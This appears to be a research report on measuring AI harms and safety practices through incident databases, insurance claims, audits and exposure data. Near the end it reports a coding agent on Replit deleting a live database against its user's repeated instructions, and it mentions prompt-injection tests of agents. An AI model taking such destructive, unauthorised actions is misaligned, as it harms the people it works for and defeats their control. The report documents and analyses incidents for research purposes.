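They first used a language model to find the matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, and to estimate how many instances of harm each one described. The matches rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and the harm count rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broad accounts covering many people at once. Two of the broad accounts produced almost the whole increase in the harm count. One assessed chatbot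 characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures people at risk and so belongs under exposure.

A similar OECD database returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Depending on the database and the counting rule, measured harm had risen threefold, sixfold or at least five-thousandfold.

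Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on usage data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million a week in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also inferred from OpenAI's published test results for successive models that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

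| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

They classified the case as mitigating, with medium confidence. To allow for error, they ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave 58.6 percent of the weight to mitigating, 31.6 percent to unclassifiable and 9.8 percent to escalating. So harm per conversation probably fell while the total number of bad responses grew.

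The result depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so the fall in harm per conversation is the fall in that rate. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its newer models are safer. Its tests also used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. An error that stayed constant over both years would not affect the trend. But the estimate applies the same rates to competitors' chatbots, so an improvement that only OpenAI made would make the whole industry look safer than it was.

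Even if the trend is accurate, it can't be credited to a particular practice. The framework treats a mitigating trend as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but successive models differ in many ways. To judge one safeguard, an analyst would have to compare conversations with and without it from the same period, using the same question to assess both groups.

### An index of incidents per unit of use

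Trout and colleagues attempted a similar calculation for frontier AI as a whole, aiming for a rate like road deaths per mile driven. They built an index of incidents and an index of usage, set each series to 1 in its first year (2023 where possible), and divided the incident index by the usage index.

The incident index averages four series. One counts entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, and another counts the lawsuits already mentioned. The other two come from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and combine measures such as content OpenAI removed, accounts Anthropic banned and reports both companies made to the American centre for missing and exploited children. The usage index covers the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts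 twice, to offset the weight of consumer use in the other series.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6 percent of their 2023 level. To see whether a single source was responsible, the analysts recalculated the ratio with each series left out in turn. It fell every time, to between 11.2 and 30.9 percent of its 2023 level. They then left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. In the exception, they left out the lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, leaving only the company disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023.

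The tests' result of 44 out of 45 is less reassuring than it sounds. Leaving out a series shows whether the finding depends on that series, but it doesn't detect a flaw that several series share. If the share of incidents that were publicly recorded fell by 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, the ratio would also fall by 80 percent with no change in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. The disclosures have the opposite problem, because a company that gets better at detecting abuse will report more of it. The closest to a like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's figures. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and its messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by only 12.5 percent, compared with an average of 56 percent a year for the combined index.

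The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which carried out the analysis, stands to gain if insurers come to see AI as insurable. AIUC acknowledges most of these weaknesses in its write-up and claims only that usage is growing faster than incidents. That is very likely true of publicly recorded incidents. The index provides little information about AI agents inside companies, where most failures stay private.

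### Choosing a unit of exposure

Business spending and total users are too crude for comparing deployers. The choice of exposure unit can reverse the conclusion. For example, firms whose staff review a chatbot's replies might use the chatbot twice as much as other firms and have 20 percent more incidents. Their relative risk would be 1.2 per policy-year, which makes review look harmful, but 0.6 per conversation, which makes it look beneficial.

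A unit close to the harmful act usually gives the fairer comparison, unless the practice being judged changes how many of those units occur. Suppose that two shops each receive 10,000 refund requests. In one, an AI agent decides all of them and makes 40 wrongful refunds. In the other, the agent decides only the 4,000 simplest, staff decide the rest, and the agent makes 16 wrongful refunds. The rate per agent decision is 0.4 percent in both shops, so the restriction seems to do nothing. Per request received, the second shop's rate is only 0.16 percent. The restriction works by reducing how many requests the agent decides, so exposure has to be measured at a point that the restriction can't affect, which here is the arrival of a request. The second shop should also count any wrongful refunds by its staff, because otherwise mistakes that moved from the agent to staff would look like mistakes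 prevented.

### Showing that a practice was in place

Most of the cyber studies relied on what firms said about themselves, and a well-documented dispute shows that a "yes" can leave unclear how widely a firm uses a practice. In 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy and stated, on a form signed by its chief executive, that it required MFA for administrative or privileged access. Ransomware hit the firm in May, the month after cover began. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers told a federal court that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall and not on the server, and asked the court to cancel the policy. That August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start (Insurance Journal,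 2022), so the court never ruled on whether ICS had misstated anything.

The ruling might not have been easy. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that the question on the application never mentioned servers. A second form did, but an administrator who needs a security badge to enter the server room and a password to log in is arguably using two factors. The signatories had also vouched for their answers only to the best of their knowledge. A "yes" in a data set can therefore be a lie, a mistake or a different reading of the question, with nothing recorded to show which.

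Firms have a financial reason to overreport the security practices they have in place. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with nine British underwriters, of whom eight relied on self-reported application forms and only one used on-site audits. The researchers also found Californian pricing documents that gave discounts of up to 25 percent for reported security. They modelled the situation as a game in which a firm can take the discount whether or not it has the required control. The insurer grants the discount without checking, because most customers never make a claim and auditing them all would waste money. If the firm suffers a breach, the insurer can either pay or audit first and refuse to pay if the control is missing.

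For the insurer, an audit after a breach pays when

share of discount claims that are false × loss > cost of the audit

Panda and colleagues used a typical loss of $170,000 and audit costs of $5,000 to $100,000. A $5,000 audit is worthwhile if more than 3 percent of the firms claiming the discount lack the control, but the threshold rises to 59 percent for a $100,000 audit. When nearly every customer has the control, the insurer does best never to audit, so the few firms without it can safely claim the discount too. This makes a widely adopted practice hard to study, because the firms needed for comparison are counted as adopters.

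The same model gives the audit rate needed to deter firms from misstating their security. In the researchers' example, the premium is $3,630, the chance of a breach is 1.5 percent a year, and a 25 percent discount is worth about $908. A firm that misstates its security loses $170,000, but only if it has a breach and the insurer audits the claim. A firm that cares only about the average outcome will therefore misstate unless the insurer audits at least 36 percent of claims after a breach. If the discount is 5 percent, auditing 7 percent is enough. Less auditing would be enough to deter cautious firms.

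The model probably understates the case for checking. It assumes that firms making a claim are no more likely than other customers to have misstated their security, but firms without a control should have more breaches. If a control prevents 80 percent of breaches, as the paper assumes for firewalls, and 10 percent of the customers who report having it do not, those customers will account for 36 percent of the breaches in that group.

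Checking firms' answers only after a claim creates a different problem for research. Suppose that a control has no effect and that 3 percent of firms make a claim with or without it. Of 1,500 firms, 1,000 say they have the control, but 100 of those do not have it. The insurer audits every claim, finds that three of the 100 misstated their security and moves them to the group without the control. The other 97 never claim, so they are not moved. The firms recorded as having the control now have 27 claims among 997, and the others have 18 among 503. The relative risk is 0.76, even though the control has no effect. An analyst can avoid this by auditing a random sample of firms regardless of their claims, or by using every firm's original answer, though that tends to make an effective control look somewhat weaker than it is.

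Outside scans do not depend on a firm's honesty, but they are much better at finding exposed login pages than at finding AI safety practices. An outsider can see that a shop has a chatbot and can try to trick it, but can't see whether an employee approves the chatbot's refunds. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could instead get data on customers' systems from cloud companies and model providers, which already hold much of it.

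### What an AI audit records

An auditor can look inside the firm, and the standard determines what the auditor records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes a two-stage audit for ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors first spend one or two days reviewing policies and documents, then interview staff, observe how the management system runs and collect evidence. The standard requires reliability testing but sets no minimum score. A certificate is decent evidence that the firm has a working process for managing AI, but it does not establish that a particular agent had a specific safeguard on a given day.

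AIUC-1 assesses the agent itself more directly. Schellman, a firm that sells audits against the standard, says AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps and then tests the system for problems such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe tool use. A separate auditor then reviews the evidence. Because AIUC writes the standard, helps firms meet it and runs the tests, researchers have good reason to ask for the test scores as well as the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, so they could show whether a system was getting better or worse.

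The evidence for individual safeguards can be weaker. AIUC-1 requires firms to keep logs of what their AI systems do. According to the copy of the standard on myctrl.tools, typical proof is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or example log entries, and the requirement comes up for review every 12 months. A screenshot can show that logging was on when it was taken. Researchers would also need to know when the firm switched logging on, whether anyone turned it off in between, and which of the firm's agents it covered.

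An analyst can answer those questions from the logs. If a firm requires human approval for large payments, its logs should show a payment, an approval and a time for each, so the analyst can calculate what share of payments went through the check. The logs can't show whether the employee read a request before approving it, although an employee who approves everything within two seconds probably did not.

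Companies may also delete logs before anyone needs them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. If a loss is discovered after three months, there may be no record of what the agent did. Full logs contain private data, so keeping them for years would be hard to justify. For a study of safety practices, a deployer could delete the conversations and keep monthly totals, such as the number of payments and the share approved.

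### A sample record

All of this can fit in a short record for each deployment. The example below is for a hypothetical shop that uses an agent to handle refunds and introduced human approval on 1 April.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, version 3.1 | Model A, version 3.1 |
| Task | Decide customers' refund requests | Decide customers' refund requests |
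| Permissions | Read orders; refund up to $500 | Read orders; refund up to $500 |
| Practice | None | Staff approve refunds over $100 |
| Start date | – | 1 April |
| Coverage | – | 92% of refunds over $100 |
| Proof | System logs | System logs |
| Volume of use | 40,000 requests | 44,000 requests |
| Wrongful refunds | 60, costing $9,000 | 44, costing $3,960 |
| Near misses | Not known | 31 refunds stopped by staff |
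| Insurance claims | None | None |

Wrongful refunds fell from 1.5 to 1 per 1,000 requests, a relative risk of 0.67, and their average cost fell from $150 to $90. A study based on insurance claims would have found nothing in either period, and a study based on near misses would have found a problem that began in April. Comparing the two periods is fair only if the shop looked for wrongful refunds the same way in both, for example by checking its accounts at the end of each month.

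The model version matters because an update could change the error rate by itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact version of the model and of any tools the agent used. A comparison of practices needs the same details for deployments that had no incident, and these are much harder to reconstruct later. If the shop had moved to a new version in mid-May, the second column would have to be split at that date, as an insurer splits a policy-year when the terms change. A higher refund limit or a new task would also require a split.

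## What public AI incident databases can and cannot show

Insurers have few AI claims to study so far, but several free, searchable public databases together hold thousands of AI incidents. These databases are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but they cannot show which safety practices prevent failures, because they contain almost nothing about systems that did not fail and a failure usually has to become public before anyone can add it.

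### The main collections

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known public database, the AI Incident Database. Members of the public send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to accept. Mengesha and colleagues found that by spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Each record normally covers one specific event. The database's *Editorial and Research Guide* requires editors to check that the harm would not have happened without the AI system, and not to treat a later lawsuit or article as a new event.

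Each record in the AI Incident Database adds one to the total, however large or small the event. One record covers a Taiwanese romance scam in which, according to prosecutors, a gang used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Another, listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), covers a Florida couple whose puppy had gone missing. Scammers used an AI-generated picture of the dog to ask them for a vet's fee.

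The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, mostly uses software to select entries for its AI incident database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then classifies each group as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or neither. The software processes news in four-day windows, so a story that resurfaces a week later can become a second incident.

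In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. In the spring, hazards made up 37 percent of the entries. Many of the hazards are only warnings, such as Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes, both dated 2 December.

The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors select entries by hand from public sources and accept submissions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database combined, so AIAAIC has at least 1,000 that the AI Incident Database lacks.

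The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, so it has the same gaps as the database.

The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents and similar autonomous systems. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. A record may describe an event, a campaign of attacks, or a weakness that a researcher demonstrated without harming anyone. Only 184 of the 487 records involve actual harm.

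| Collection | Size | Who selects entries | What one record covers | Safeguards | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,800 (November 2026) | Editors, from public submissions | A specific event | Optional notes on causes | No standard field |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565, including hazards (December 2026) | Software, from news reports | A group of articles on one event | No | No standard field |
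| AIAAIC | At least 1,000 beyond the AI Incident Database | Editors, from public sources and submissions | An incident or controversy | No standard field | No standard field |
| MIT tracker | Drawn from the AI Incident Database | MIT researchers | Same as the AI Incident Database | No standard field | Severity rating |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 (September 2026) | Researchers at a security vendor | An event, campaign or weakness | Yes, but outcome unknown for 390 | Too rarely to use |

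None of the five databases records exposure, meaning how much people use AI. The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model and cite an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, but their own records have no equivalent of passenger miles. The OECD publishes incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, but it depends on what journalists choose to cover rather than on how much AI is used.

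### From harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident at Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, passed all six and became number 1823 in the AI Incident Database.

Weill Cornell detected the problem on 6 September 2026, when it learned that a radiology research project had used patients' health information without authorisation. Staff also had to recognise that AI tools were involved and keep a record of what had happened. If they had treated the case as an ordinary privacy breach, it would probably not have reached the AI Incident Database. Weill Cornell then disclosed the case in a public notice to patients, as American law requires for many breaches of health data. By mid-November someone had found the notice and the database had captured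 it. The case also had to fall within the database's scope. Weill Cornell saw no sign that anyone had misused the information, so a collection limited to proven harm might have left the case out, but the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses.

Most firms have less reason to publish such a notice. Suppose that employees put confidential data into AI tools without permission 10,000 times in a year, and that robotaxis injure pedestrians equally often. With invented percentages, the filters might work like this:

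| Filter | Data misuse: share passing | Cases left | Robotaxi injuries: share passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40% | 4,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Attribution | 70% | 2,800 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 1,400 | 100% | 9,000 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 140 | 90% | 8,100 |
| Capture | 50% | 70 | 80% | 6,480 |
| Scope | 80% | 56 | 100% | 6,480 |

Only 0.56 percent of the data misuse cases reach the database, although only one filter stops more than 60 percent of the cases it receives. The database contains 116 robotaxi injuries for every case of data misuse, even though the two happened equally often.

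A safety practice can itself change these percentages. Suppose the firms start logging what their staff enter into AI tools, which deters 30 percent of the misuse but doubles the detection rate to 80 percent. Cases fall from 10,000 to 7,000, but database entries rise from 56 to 78, so anyone who judged logging by the database would conclude that it causes harm.

The real percentages are mostly unknown, but some evidence exists on individual filters. On detection, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A firm that relied on its monitors alone could have missed many of these. On capture, Mengesha and colleagues report that the American road-safety regulator recorded 1,021 crashes of automated vehicles in 2025, most of which damaged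 only property. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 18 incidents involving autonomous machines of any kind, including delivery robots and a naval vessel. Even for robotaxis, most minor crashes are never added to the database.

### Which harms get in

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to be included if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and if it harms an identifiable English-speaking person who can complain. A chatbot that gives a shocking answer to an American customer is a typical case. Discrimination that victims challenge in court is moderately likely to be included, and slow, widespread harm is the least likely. For example, if a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes, no single resident may have the means to bring a case, and the lender may replace the model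 before anyone notices the pattern.

Public incident databases also tend to omit routine business failures. The hypothetical shop whose agent made 104 wrongful refunds in six months would have no reason to announce them, and few journalists would be interested. These failures matter most for judging deployers' safety practices because they are frequent enough to count and closely tied to safeguards such as human approval.

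The interests of a few people can also shape a collection. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, says that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a deliberate search of older local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. In the Agent Incident Registry, one security research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted.

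### What researchers have done with the records

Company filings could fill some of these gaps if firms used them to report AI failures. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They combined the three sources into 9,001 distinct incidents, identified the companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of those companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of each.

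For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these incidents (950), no company involved disclosed that type of risk at either point, and in 44.5 percent at least one disclosed it both times. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

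The matching was generous, because a general warning that a company's AI may make mistakes counted as disclosure of any later mistake of that type. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent. Most of these incidents had already been in the news. Companies are presumably even less likely to report failures that nobody outside has noticed, so the filings are a poor way to find incidents the databases miss. The filings are least informative about companies that only deployed a system, which had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 24 percent of incidents, compared with 58 percent for companies that only provided one.

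Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used the same three collections to study harm to children. They found 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently labelled the harm to the child, any wider harm, and the failure most directly involved, then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150 incidents, their initial agreement was acceptable for types of harm (0.73, where 1 is perfect) but only moderate for types of failure (0.67).

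The most common harms were to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, 316 of them involving sexualised depictions. Psychological harm came next with 409. The failures divided as follows:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or oversight | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. They are very likely right, because many victims never used the system. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. But the 59 percent figure may be due in large part to the sources. Journalists can see that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds and that the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with them, but they usually can't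 see what in its training caused this. Coders who work from news reports will therefore find more deployment failures than model failures. The researchers say that their figures describe public reports, not how often children are harmed, and they treat their findings on failures as provisional.

In Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), Verisk, which sells data to insurers, estimates that about 77 percent of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some form of insurance impact. The article does not give the database, the number of incidents or the test for "impact". The figure is plausible if it means that some existing type of policy might cover the loss. It does not mean that 77 percent of the victims had such a policy, or that any of them claimed. Insurers could not use it to set prices either, because the share of incidents that might lead to claims does not show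 how often a customer will make one.

### Why the records cannot show that a practice works

The Agent Incident Registry contains a comparison that looks like evidence for human approval. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents involved actual harm. For agents that needed a person's approval for important actions, the share was only 8 percent. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this as an effect of autonomy, and their breakdown by type of record supports the warning:

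| Records involving actual harm | Approval required | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks and spontaneous failures | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the records about agents with an approval step come from security researchers, who rarely harm anyone when they demonstrate a weakness. In the other group, more than half the records describe real attacks or failures. The gap between 8 and 54 percent therefore mostly reflects how the cases were found. Among real attacks and failures, the share with harm is no lower where approval was required, but only two records fit that description, far too few to support a conclusion.

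More records would not solve the problem. If an approval step stops 99 of every 100 wrong payments, a database can contain only the one that goes through. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported" and that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail or how well a safeguard works. The registry leaves out everyone who came to no harm, as do At-Bay's figures on the victims of the Akira ransomware group. At-Bay could count the unharmed firms from its own customer records, but no one has a list of all the AI agents in use that shows which have an approval step.

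The records are also poor evidence of which safeguards the failed systems had. The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 cases do not show how any safeguard performed. The other 97 cases are probably not typical, because a report is more likely to mention a safeguard when an attacker got past it.

Practices that reduce severity are especially hard to judge. Suppose a spending limit cuts a loss from $500,000 to $500. The smaller loss will probably never reach a journalist, so the recorded incidents at firms with spending limits will mostly be ones where the limit failed. An analyst who compared the recorded losses might find no benefit from the limits. Near misses could reveal some of the successes, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting them in AI.

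### What the records are good for

A single well-documented case can show that a type of failure is possible, and many cases together can expose gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. But 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker, which InjecAgent does not test for, and 87 of those failures caused actual harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

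Cases can also suggest causes, and therefore practices worth testing. In the Replit case, an instruction was not enough to stop a coding agent from writing to a live database, which suggests that a firm should not give an agent write access to one at all. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They argue that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule, so a developer should assess whole conversations as well as individual replies. Both proposals are sensible, but a case can't show how much harm they would prevent.

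Databases also put a lower bound on harm, which is enough to refute a claim that some kind of failure never happens. Researchers first have to remove duplicates and reports too broad to count as single incidents, and many records describe allegations rather than confirmed harm. The true figure may be far higher than the bound. In the self-harm example, the OECD monitor yielded three separate cases for a year with an estimated 4 million bad responses.

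Finally, researchers can take cases from the records and recruit their own comparison group. Lawyers' use of AI would suit such a study. At least eight of the incidents in Atherton's list for May to July 2026 concern errors in court filings, such as quotations or precedents that an AI system had apparently invented. For each law firm involved, researchers could recruit several others that had used AI to prepare filings for the same court in the same months, without such errors. They could then ask every firm whether it had required a lawyer to look up each citation before filing. Judges and opposing lawyers read all of these filings, so an error by a comparison firm would have had a similar chance of coming to light. The researchers would need dated evidence of each firm's rules, because a firm that a judge has reprimanded will probably have added a check since.

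## Insurance claims, required reports and the reasons firms withhold incidents

Most business failures that involve AI never make the news, so researchers need records that firms share only in confidence. Insurers get these records when customers file claims, and regulators get them when the law requires firms to report. At the end of 2026, neither has much that would help judge a safety practice. Insurers already pay for AI losses but seldom label them as AI-related, and the new reporting laws cover only severe incidents, mostly at a few companies.

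### Policies that cover, exclude or ignore AI

Suppose an engineering firm's AI software miscalculates the load on a balcony and the balcony collapses. The firm's professional liability policy will probably pay, because it covers negligent design and makes no exception for software. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this "silent AI" cover with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling a new product, cyber insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect AI insurance to grow in the same way and think worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated or unwarranted.

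Sasha Romanosky and a RAND colleague, Celine Robinson, spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that insurers file with American regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that they sorted insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses and some cover them explicitly, but the largest group does neither. These are the main exclusions and sellers they identified:

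| Insurer or form | Treatment of AI losses |
|---|---|
| ISO optional exclusions (January 2026) | Remove injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability cover |
| Berkley exclusion | Removes losses from almost any involvement with AI, including staff training and public statements about it |
| Munich Re | Covers deployers and developers for underperforming models, hallucination, bias, privacy breaches and harmful content |
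| AXA XL addition (late 2024) | Covers firms that build their own AI for poisoned training data, disputes over rights to that data and breaches of the EU AI Act |
| Coalition addition (March 2024) | Covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| Armilla and AIUC | Sell standalone AI policies |

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording used in more than 80 percent of American property and liability policies. Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers have adopted ISO's AI exclusions. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times) reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators to approve their own exclusions, but these requests do not show how many customers have lost cover.

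Few firms seem to have replaced that cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the gap, but the RAND study supports the claim. It found no standalone AI policy on file in the admitted market, where state regulators review policy forms, so specialists must be selling theirs elsewhere.

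*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports on a Geneva Association survey of 600 people in six countries who help choose their company's insurance. More than 90 percent saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Respondents didn't have to buy anything, though, and the insurers behind the survey would like to sell the cover. A more useful finding for researchers is that interest was higher among firms that use generative AI heavily or had already had a serious failure. If those firms are the ones that buy, their claims will overstate how often a typical deployer has a loss. An insurer could still compare buyers that use a given safety practice with buyers that don't.

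Exclusions will change the claims record too. ISO's wording removes injury "arising out of" generative AI. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft one page of a design that later failed, the insurer could blame the AI and the firm could blame the engineer. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns its money arranging cover, but the concern is reasonable. When a policy doesn't mention AI, neither side gains by establishing AI's part in a loss, because the insurer usually owes the same amount either way. An exclusion gives the insurer a reason to look for AI involvement and the customer a reason not to report it. If AI claims fall over the next few years, an analyst will need data on denied claims to tell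 whether failures became rarer or exclusions became more common.

### The claims so far

Businesses rank AI second in the annual risk survey by Allianz, one of the largest insurers, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Allianz's *AI Risk* had likewise argued in July that losses lag behind the perceived danger. The company is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros, and Michael Daum, the head of its AI claims centre, calls confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but Allianz sells policies that cover such losses, so it benefits when businesses believe the hidden risk is large.

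Allianz divides AI losses into four types, which would test quite different precautions:

| Type of loss | Allianz's example | Precaution it could help judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: an AI system causes the harm | A truck crash in which a driver-assist system allegedly missed a vehicle in the blind spot | Testing and human supervision |
| AI-related: a legal or governance dispute about AI | Investors sue a company for exaggerating its use of AI ("AI washing") | Checks on public statements |
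| AI-accelerated: AI increases the scale of an attack or fraud | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million | The victim's payment checks |
| AI-dependency: reliance on AI makes another failure costlier | A retailer whose warehouses fell back on paper when its platform went down | Backup plans |

Only the first type gives much evidence about practices such as human approval of an agent's actions. Suppose approval halves direct losses, and direct losses make up a fifth of the claims an insurer labels as AI. Total AI claims would then fall by only 10 percent, a relative risk of 0.9, and approval would look nearly useless. Marsh McLennan's figures on multi-factor authentication had the same problem because they counted cyber events of every kind.

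AI-washing claims may be the easiest of these to count, because investors' lawsuits are public. Investors filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, according to two sources cited in Hinton's article. A rise like that could account for most of the change in a count of AI claims, even if AI systems behaved no differently.

Other lawsuits have a similar drawback. Romanosky and Robinson examined a database of 249 suits over generative AI, of which 60 percent concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 American suits from 2020 to 2025, a count from the broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurance start-up Testudo. The two counts cover much the same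 period, so the threefold gap suggests that they are based on very different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

The best-known AI loss comes from that group. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. The suit concerned pirated books that Anthropic used in training, so it offers no evidence on whether release testing or monitoring prevents harm. It would still far outweigh every refund error and data leak in a table of average claim costs.

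The firms that sell AI insurance have said what they would cover, but they have not published a claims history.

### Why claims arrive late and without an AI label

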